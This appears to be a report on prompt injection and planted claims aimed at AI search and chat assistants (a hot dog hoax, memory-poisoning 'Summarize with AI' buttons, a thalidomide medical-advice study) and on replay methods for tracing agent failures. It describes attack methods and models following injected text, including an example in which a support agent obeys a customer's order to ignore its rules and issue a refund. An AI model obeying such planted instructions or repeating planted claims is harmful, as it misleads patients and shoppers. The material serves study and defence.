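Authors can also influence AI reviewers without giving them any instruction. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* (2026) reports an experiment on 100 papers in which researchers reworded only the abstract, about 3.5% of the text. Combining three rewriting strategies raised the AI's rating for more than 60% of the papers. *No Hidden Prompts Needed!* (2026) distinguishes hidden text, which it calls a security flaw that developers can patch, from flaws in how AI reviewers judge papers. Filtering out invisible text does not stop an AI reviewer from scoring the same research higher when the abstract sounds better.

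## Planted text that changes product recommendations and medical advice

Businesses that want a search assistant to recommend them can plant claims or instructions where the assistant will find them. A planted claim is false or one-sided information, such as "Acme makes the safest car seats." A planted instruction tells the assistant to do something, such as "recommend Acme first."

People use search assistants to find information on web pages, so developers can't train a model to ignore the claims there the way they can train it to ignore instructions. A planted claim that the model repeats is therefore bad data from a tool rather than a prompt injection.

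### A hot dog contest that never happened

In early 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology reporter, published a page on his own website titled "The Best Tech Journalists at Eating Hot Dogs". He ranked himself first, claiming to have eaten 7.5 hot dogs at the 2026 South Dakota Hot Dog International, an event he had made up. The list also included real reporters, who had given permission, and a few invented ones.

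Within 24 hours, Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking as fact, as Germain recounts in Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, Google's Gemini copied his text almost word for word in both the Gemini app and AI Overviews. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the claim, possibly because it classified the page as unreliable or because its search had not found the page yet.

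Germain asked the companies for comment. By his paraphrase, they told him that they already knew about the problem and were working on it.

The answers soon changed. When Gizmodo tried the question, Google's overview stated that no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive hot dog eating. ChatGPT produced a list of hypothetical champions, and after more prompting it attributed Germain's title to a single misleading or humorous source.

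The companies may have fixed something, but the publicity could also explain the change, because a search now returned articles that called the contest a hoax. Germain had planted another false page, about traffic police who excel at hula-hooping, which presumably got less coverage. When the presenter of the Scientific American podcast searched for these officers during the interview, Google's overview named Sergeant Danny Chen of Portland, whom Germain had invented.

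### Which planted claims spread

Hardly anyone searches for journalists who eat hot dogs, so Germain's page had no competition. Google's advice to eat rocks arose from the same shortage of serious pages, but nobody had planted the joke behind it to fool a search engine.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a page that put her first in a later contest in Paris, but the assistant she tested still named Germain as champion. Germain thinks this was because several pages now repeated his claim, including his own BBC article, which called it false. If he is right, articles that expose a planted claim can help spread it.

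*AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes an experiment with a similar result. Researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools tend to cite, and four tools cited it within a week. Their posts on other topics mostly had no effect. The invented concept may have done so much better because it had no accurate pages to compete with.

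Some commercial questions have few independent answers. Germain found that a brand of cannabis gummies had got AI tools to repeat its false claim that its products were "free from side effects". Answers about hair transplant clinics in Turkey and companies that sell gold for retirement accounts came from promotional press releases. He also mentions a study in which ChatGPT was asked for the best product of some kind. In about 44% of cases, it cited a blog post in which a company ranked itself first.

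Chatbots also direct people to fake shops. *AI Chatbots Won’t Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports a test in which the company Podqi asked three chatbots where to buy about 151 brands. Perplexity showed a risky site in 15% of its answers, ChatGPT in 8% and Gemini in 4%. These sites impersonated real retailers, revived defunct ones or sold knock-offs. Of the answers that showed a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% included it without comment and 9% warned the shopper against it.

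Smaller brands had the worst results, which again fits a shortage of good pages. But fake shops can appear in ordinary search results too, and Podqi's figures do not establish that anyone built these sites to target chatbots.

Google now lists "attempting to manipulate generative AI responses" as a form of spam in its search policies. It added the wording on 15 May 2026 to clarify existing rules, according to PPC Land (2026). Sites that break the rules can rank lower or not appear in search results at all. ForkLog reports that Google had already detected planted instructions on web pages in April, including some from site owners who wanted AI systems to recommend their business.

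### Buttons that add a company to an assistant's memory

Some websites offer a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's own AI assistant with a request already filled in. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that companies were adding a second request, for the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source or recommend it in future.

Microsoft's security researchers found at least 50 prompts of this kind in links that passed through email over 60 days. The prompts came from 31 real businesses in 14 industries, including finance, health and legal services. One of the businesses sold security products. The most aggressive prompts told the assistant to remember whole passages of marketing copy. Free tools for making such buttons are advertised as helping a website "build presence in AI memory".

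The assistant receives this text as the user's own message, and a user is entitled to tell an assistant what to remember. Training a model to distrust commands on web pages therefore gives little protection. The text is still an injection, because the user wanted a summary and never meant to endorse the company.

Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many people clicked or whether their assistants' recommendations changed. In a demonstration with a fictional website, one click added the site to an assistant's saved memories as a trusted source. The examples of harm, such as a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong cloud supplier, are hypothetical.

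A planted memory could change an assistant's advice a lot or hardly at all. Microsoft says the effect varied between assistants and over time, and that some behaviours reported earlier no longer worked in its own Copilot. A researcher could measure the bias by asking an assistant the same product questions with and without the planted memory.

### How one click can bias later answers

One click can have a lasting effect because the application saves notes outside the model and supplies them again later. In an invented example, it might work like this:

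1. A visitor to an accounting firm's blog clicks the button to get a summary of an article on tax.
2. The assistant writes the summary and saves a note that the firm is a trusted source on finance.
3. The conversation ends. In an assistant without memory, the planted text would have no further effect.
4. Weeks later, the same person asks for help choosing a pension. The application adds the saved notes to the conversation before the model receives it.
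5. The model treats the note as the user's own preference and may favour the firm's products or its opinion of other companies' products.

An assistant stores the note about the accounting firm in the same way it stores the fact that its user is vegetarian. Nothing in the note indicates that a stranger wrote it, and it can affect the answer to any question the model connects with finance. Microsoft adds that an assistant that trusts a whole website may also trust the comments and forum posts there, which anybody can write.

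The user is unlikely to notice, because the pension conversation contains no link or odd instruction, and a single recommendation of a real firm looks like ordinary advice. A tester who asked the same question from a new account would get an unbiased answer, because the fault is in the user's saved notes.

Microsoft advises people to review their assistant's memory and delete entries they do not recognise. An application could also ask for confirmation before it saves an entry, though frequent requests would annoy people. Recording where each entry came from would be only limited help, because the record would name a message from the user as the source.

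### Altered messages in simulated medical consultations

Lee, Jun and colleagues measured the effect of planted text on medical advice more directly by simulating conversations between patients and three small commercial models. *JAMA Network Open* published their study, *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, in December 2025.

The researchers wrote 12 six-turn scenarios. In each, the patient described a complaint, the model assessed it, and the patient asked for treatment. A program added the planted text to that request before the model received it. The model gave its main recommendation in the fourth turn, and the last two turns covered safety and follow-up. Each model went through every scenario three times with the planted text and three times without, for a total of 108 altered conversations and 108 controls.

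In the less dangerous scenarios, the planted text used details of the patient's case to make an unsuitable treatment, such as red ginseng for diabetes, seem reasonable. In the most dangerous ones, it cited clinical guidelines or meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of other studies) that did not exist. These attacks combined a planted instruction with a planted claim.

The table shows the percentage of altered conversations in which the model gave the unsafe recommendation.

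| Model | Main recommendation | Follow-up advice |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100.0 | 83.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 100.0 | 86.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 83.3 | 38.9 |
| All three | 94.4 | 69.4 |

Without the planted text, the models made an unsafe main recommendation in 3.7% of conversations. The difference was smaller in the follow-up advice on opioids, where the bad advice still appeared in half of the conversations with planted text and, in a milder form, in 27.8% of those without it. Opioids are a legitimate treatment for some kinds of pain, so the models sometimes suggested them even without planted text.

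The most dangerous recommendation was to give thalidomide, which causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant woman with nausea. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite recommended it in all six of their altered conversations. Claude 3 Haiku refused in all three of its conversations.

The paper reports a success rate of 91.7% (33 of 36 conversations) for the scenarios it classes as extremely harmful. But it lists five such scenarios with nine conversations each, or 45 in total, and its refusal counts imply that 42 of those succeeded, or 93.3%. The paper seems to have swapped this group with the next most harmful one, though correcting this hardly changes the result.

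### The same attack on larger models

In October 2025, Lee and colleagues repeated the thalidomide scenario with three of the strongest models then available. This time, code running in the patient's browser added hidden instructions to the opening message. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended thalidomide in all five conversations, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did in four. In the fifth, Claude began to use the planted material and then corrected itself. No model recommended the drug in the control conversations.

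Five conversations per model are too few to estimate the attack's success rate precisely. An attack that worked 55% of the time would still succeed in all five conversations about one time in 20. The results do rule out the possibility that these models almost always refuse. Developers have since replaced all three models.

The set-up also limits what the results mean for patients. Lee and colleagues suggest that a compromised browser extension could alter messages in this way. But an attacker with that much control over a browser could often rewrite the answer on the screen without fooling the model. And because the planted text was part of the patient's message, nothing marked it as written by someone else. The experiment is better evidence that a model will accept invented medical research from an apparent user than that hospitals face this attack.

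False medical claims can also mislead models when the text contains no instructions. EMARKETER's *ChatGPT Health shows inconsistent safety safeguards in high-risk medical scenarios* describes a study in which nine models accepted fabricated medical information in 32% of the original prompts. One example was a hospital discharge note that advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, which several models did not flag as unsafe. The 32% is not comparable with the 94.4% from the simulated consultations because the models, material and definition of failure differed.

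### Resistance rates in 2026

Developers have made models much better at resisting planted instructions. A general prompt injection test by the security firm Gray Swan measures how often an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. The Decoder reports a rate of 2.0% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, compared with 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. The rate was 2.6% for Claude Mythos 5 and 2.8% for Claude Fable 5. When Opus 5 operated a web browser, attacks failed in all 129 test scenarios.

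If the scenarios were a random sample of possible attacks, a result of zero in 129 would still be consistent with a true rate of up to about 2.3%. The Decoder also notes that OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), published on 1 September with Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, describes Mythos 5.1 as the company's most robust model so far on an external test of indirect prompt injection.

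These figures may not apply to shopping or medical advice. Anthropic reports the largest gains for Opus 5 in coding, computer use and browsing, where an outside source supplies the hostile text. But in Microsoft's links and Lee's consultations, the hostile text was in the user's own message. The tests are even less informative about planted claims, since a model could ignore every command on Germain's page and still repeat that he won the contest.

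### Many attempts at a low rate

The attack success rate for a single model can also vary widely between settings. VentureBeat describes results for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. In a restricted coding environment, the attack failed in all 200 attempts. When the model reasoned at length and operated a computer through its graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without extra safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the attacker had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

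If each attempt has the same probability $p$ of success and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

At a 17.8% success rate per attempt, the formula gives a cumulative success rate above 78.6% by the eighth attempt. Opus 4.6 resisted the attacks much better than that, presumably because some were easy and others nearly impossible, so repeating the latter achieved little. The formula can therefore overstate the risk when one attacker keeps trying the same thing.

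Small success rates add up over repeated attempts. An attack that works once in 1,000 independent attempts has a 1.5% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts and a 63% chance within 1,000. Text planted on a public web page can easily get that many attempts, because each time an assistant reads the page counts as one. If a million assistants read it, about 1,000 would follow the instruction at that rate, and each could give bad advice to a different person.

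An attacker can also test different wordings on an ordinary account and publish a page with only one that works. Users who come across that page could face a much higher risk than the average rate.

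## Tracing a bad output to its cause

Outsiders could not determine why New York's chatbot gave illegal advice, and xAI and Musk gave different explanations for Grok's antisemitic posts. Someone with access to the application can often use a replay test to decide between such explanations.

### Replaying a request

The basic test has four steps:

1. Save everything the model received before the bad answer.
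2. Run that request again many times without changes, and count the bad answers.
3. Replace one component, such as the model or a tool return, and run the request the same number of times.
4. Put that component back, replace a different one, and repeat.

One replay proves little, because chance affects which tokens the model picks. Setting the temperature, which controls this randomness, to zero reduces the variation but doesn't eliminate it. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, attributes the remaining variation to rounding in the arithmetic and to the way online services batch requests. When Gurram ran GPT-4o-mini twice on the same tasks at temperature zero, the answers to about 15% of the tasks were judged right in one run and wrong in the other.

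The test needs these records:

- the exact model version, since the supplier may update a model without changing its name
- the full system prompt, including any lines that other code adds
- the conversation, with every tool return and retrieved passage in its original order
- anything the application had saved about the user
- the settings, such as the temperature and the list of available tools.

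In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems and had a language model look for the step that caused each failure. The model found the right step 30% of the time with complete records of the runs, but only 17% of the time without the agents' inputs and the description of the system.

### An invented lettings assistant

Suppose a letting agency runs a chat assistant in a city where landlords must accept housing vouchers. An applicant with a voucher asks about a flat, and the assistant turns them away. The agency's engineer replays the request 200 times and gets the same bad answer 62% of the time.

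The engineer sees three possible causes. The agency recently changed models, the database returned only part of the flat's record, and the listing includes free text that the landlord wrote. The engineer tests each one with another 200 replays. All the figures are invented.

| Version of the request | Applicant turned away | Change in points | Standard error of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 62% | | |
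| Earlier model | 60% | −2 | 4.9 |
| Complete database returns | 58% | −4 | 4.9 |
| Listing's free text removed | 3% | −59 | 3.6 |

The standard error shows how far a measured rate typically strays from the true one by chance. For a rate $p$ in $n$ replays it is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.62 \times 0.38}{200}} \approx 0.034$$

or about 3.4 points. A comparison of two rates includes the chance error of both, which is why the last column is mostly higher than 3.4. The changes of 2 and 4 points are smaller than their standard errors, so they could easily be chance. The drop of 59 points is about 16 times its standard error.

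Only the last change is informative, and the other two results don't fully rule out the model or the database as causes. Making the database return complete results could still reduce the true rate by up to about 14 points. The engineer would need about 1,200 replays of each version for a 4-point change to be twice its standard error.

Removing the free text also shortens the prompt, which could itself affect the answer. The engineer can check this by replacing the text with harmless text of the same length. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, include this kind of placebo among four ways to alter what an agent has seen. Another is to keep the words and change who appears to have written them. In an experiment they cite, relabelling the source of a wrong claim this way made models 23 to 93 percentage points more likely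 to correct it.

If the placebo also brings the rate down to about 3%, the engineer can delete one sentence of the listing at a time and may find a note from the landlord that says "no vouchers". The agency can then keep such notes out of the model's input. The model's tendency to follow the note may still be part of the problem. The earlier model could share that weakness, so a better test would use a model from another developer. Nobody has reported such a test for Grok.

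### When two faults combine

The engineer did not test the system prompt. Suppose that prompt tells the assistant to apply each landlord's requirements, and the assistant turns the applicant away only when given both this instruction and the landlord's note. Removing the note would still cut the rate to 3%, so the engineer would blame the note alone.

Suppose instead that the prompt contains an old line saying that the agency does not accept vouchers, and that either this line or the note is enough to cause the bad answer. The next table shows the rates in each situation.

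| Faulty text in the request | If both faults are needed | If either fault is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Note and prompt line | 62% | 62% |
| Note only | 3% | 62% |
| Prompt line only | 3% | 62% |
| Neither | 3% | 3% |

When a bad output requires both faults, removing either one lowers the rate of bad outputs by 59 points. An engineer who added the two effects would get 118 points, twice the actual drop from removing both. When either fault alone is enough to cause the bad output, removing one at a time changes nothing, and the engineer would wrongly conclude that both are harmless.

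Testing every combination avoids both mistakes, but the number of runs doubles with each added component. Two components require four versions of the request, while ten require 1,024, or more than 200,000 runs at 200 replays each.

Shah uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors. For the lettings assistant, this would mean removing the components in a random order, noting how much the rate falls at each removal, and averaging each component's falls over many orders. In a simulated agent that failed only when two particular steps both went wrong, the method attributed 0.44 and 0.45 of a total effect of 0.91 to those steps and almost nothing to a third, harmless step.

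The note and the prompt line would each have a Shapley value of 29.5 points in both columns of the table. But the agency could fix the problem by removing one of them in the first situation and would have to remove both in the second. The method is therefore useful for narrowing a long list of possible causes, but the engineer still has to test combinations of those that remain.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a fault of this kind in April 2026. Anthropic added a prompt instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100 unless the task needed more. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm, but that the instruction, combined with other prompt changes, made the agent worse at coding. Engineers later ran a wider set of tests, removing lines from the prompt to measure the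 effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction four days after releasing it.

### Restarting an agent partway through

An agent may make its decisive mistake many steps before the final answer. In an example from Shah, a customer's message tells a support agent to ignore its rules and issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to pay, issues the refund and writes a polite confirmation. The mistake is the decision to pay, which comes one step before the refund call that causes the harm.

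To find that decision, Shah restarts the run from each step and lets the agent choose again. Restarting at an early step also lets the agent redo every later step, so a harmless early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore picks the latest step where choosing again still changes the outcome.

A restart is only informative if the files, databases and other conditions are the same as before. Pakhomov and Nijkamp tested this at 24 points in simulated agent tasks where tools failed at random in either 5% or 20% of calls. They used a fixed program in place of a model, so any difference had to come from the restart.

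The restored copies always agreed with each other, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases at the lower failure rate and 20 at the higher one. The saved state omitted the current position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which calls failed. Once the researchers saved that too, all 24 matched. An engineer who only compared the restored copies with each other would have missed the problem, as would one who only checked the final result, which was the same every time.

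Some real runs cannot be repeated exactly. *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) reports that 70 of 94 coding-agent runs replayed exactly. Most of the others printed something unpredictable, such as a random token, and the researchers left them out.

Luck can also make a harmless step look like the cause of a failure. *CausalFlow* (2026) counts a step as responsible if at least one replacement for it turns the failure into a success. If an agent has a 10% chance of succeeding each time it restarts from a certain step, five replacements that don't improve that chance would still produce at least one success 41% of the time.

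Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, correct for this with a placebo. They asked 13 models to study 62 failed runs in a simulated online shop's back office and to replace one action in each. They then restarted the agent five times with the new action and five times with the original one, which served as the placebo, and scored the model on the difference in success rates. Grok 4.7 had the highest score, 51.3 points, but the differences between models were too uncertain to rank them. There were 5 runs that no model could repair.

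A repair can succeed without identifying the original cause. If an agent misreads a refund policy early on, replacing a much later action with one that shows it the policy again may be enough to make the run succeed.

### Asking a model to find the fault

Replaying every step of a long run takes a lot of computation, so developers also ask a language model to read the record and identify the step that went wrong. Shah reports that the best method in 2025 found the right step about 14% of the time on Who&When, a set of failed runs by teams of agents.

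Newer models identify the right step more often. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several on the same benchmark, and the table shows how often each was correct.

| Model | Short runs, about 9 steps | Long runs, about 29 steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.4% | 35.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.8% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 50.8% | 35.7% |
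| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.0% | 39.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42.9% | 28.6% |

The percentages for long runs are all multiples of 1/28, so the test probably included only 28 long runs, and one more correct answer would add 3.6 points. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result on 126 of the short runs, where the best method found the step 45.2% of the time and random guessing found it 11.9% of the time.

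Small models may detect more than their outputs show. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Qwen 7B, an open model, and it picked the right step in 47.6% of short runs, while the model itself named that step in at most 14.3%. But the classifier learned from labelled examples, so it may partly have learned where in a run the labelled step usually comes.

A method for identifying the step where an agent failed can score well without reading the run. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always naming the last step was right 67% to 96% of the time in their data. They then used replay to look for a step that had made success impossible, and found one in only 66 of 596 failures. In most of the others, the agent had given up while it could still have finished the task, and the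 label marked the point where it stopped. On the failures that replay could confirm, always naming the last step did little better than chance.

People also disagree about which step to blame. When Chen and colleagues had experts label failures independently, the experts' agreement on the step was 0.64, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. *Who&When Pro* avoids these judgements by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then inserting one error, so the cause of each of its 12,326 failures is known.

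A model that reads a record can find something that accompanied a failure but cannot confirm that it caused the failure. *SIRCA* (2026) adds that even experiments cannot easily separate the step where an error began from later steps that passed it on if they measure only the final outcome. A model's verdict is around 50% accurate at best, so it is more useful as a suggestion of what to replay first. Chen and colleagues raised accuracy from 30.3% to 33.3% by re-running the suspected steps.

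### Checks that miss the error

A replay test also depends on recognising bad answers. In the lettings example, a check for rude language alone would pass every polite refusal, so the measured bad-answer rate would be zero in all four versions.

Gurram measured how much the choice of check matters. Seven models did the same tasks with and without one deliberate error in the first tool call, such as a request for the weather in Manchester instead of London. Gurram scored the 1,085 pairs of runs in three ways.

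| How the answers were checked | Change in error rate after the wrong call |
|---|---|
| A program that compared calls and values with the correct ones | +22.0 points |
| A majority vote of three language models | +2.5 points |
| A search for words from a reference text | −3.2 points |

The deliberate error seemed to make the agents slightly better when their answers were graded by the word search, which had also passed many invented answers. The three language models compared answers with the same reference text, which described the task but did not give the correct temperature. They marked about two thirds of answers wrong even without the deliberate error, so their results changed little when it was added.

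A judge that is too strict can be as uninformative as one that is too lenient. When Naagarajan and Streif used a Mistral model to judge whether agents had completed their tasks, it labeled 99% of the runs as failures.

In deployed applications, weak checks can leave a fault undiscovered for weeks. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) classes 53% of 36 public incidents as silent, meaning that people found them only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review. The true share may be higher, since undiscovered faults cannot be in the sample. Some of the incidents involved older software, such as the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting system.

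### A fault in the servers

Sometimes the fault is in the computers that run the model, even though the training, tools and instructions are all sound. In September 2025 Anthropic described three such faults, which had made Claude's answers worse during August and early September.

According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, the first fault began on 5 August and sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for much longer conversations. At first it affected 0.8% of the model's requests, but a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made it more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16%. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server.

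Another fault occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that rarely belonged in the answer, so a question in English might get a reply with Thai characters in the middle. The last fault was in a compiler, a program that translates code for a particular kind of chip. It could remove the most probable next token from the model's options. If that token was part of a correct date or name, the model would have to write something else. Anthropic did not report how many answers became false as a result.

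The faults were hard to find for several reasons:

- They overlapped and had different symptoms on different platforms, so users' reports seemed to contradict each other.
- Anthropic's tests did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake.
- Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the conversations that had gone wrong.
- The compiler fault came and went depending on what had run before it, and even on whether debugging tools were on.

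An older patch had also been hiding the compiler fault. Engineers removed it in August because they thought they had fixed the problem it addressed.

A replay test can easily miss faults like these. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server at random, 200 replays will reach one 1.6 times on average, and there is a 20% chance that none will. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so a user could get a whole conversation of poor answers that an engineer could not reproduce. Replay records should therefore include which server handled the request, but customers of an online model normally cannot see this.

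Differences between the version under test and the one customers use can also hide a fault. In March 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code so that when a user returned after more than an hour, it would delete the model's earlier reasoning once. Because of a bug, it kept deleting reasoning at every turn, and the agent became forgetful and repetitive. Two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce inside the company, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause. Anthropic has since said that more of its staff will use the exact public version.
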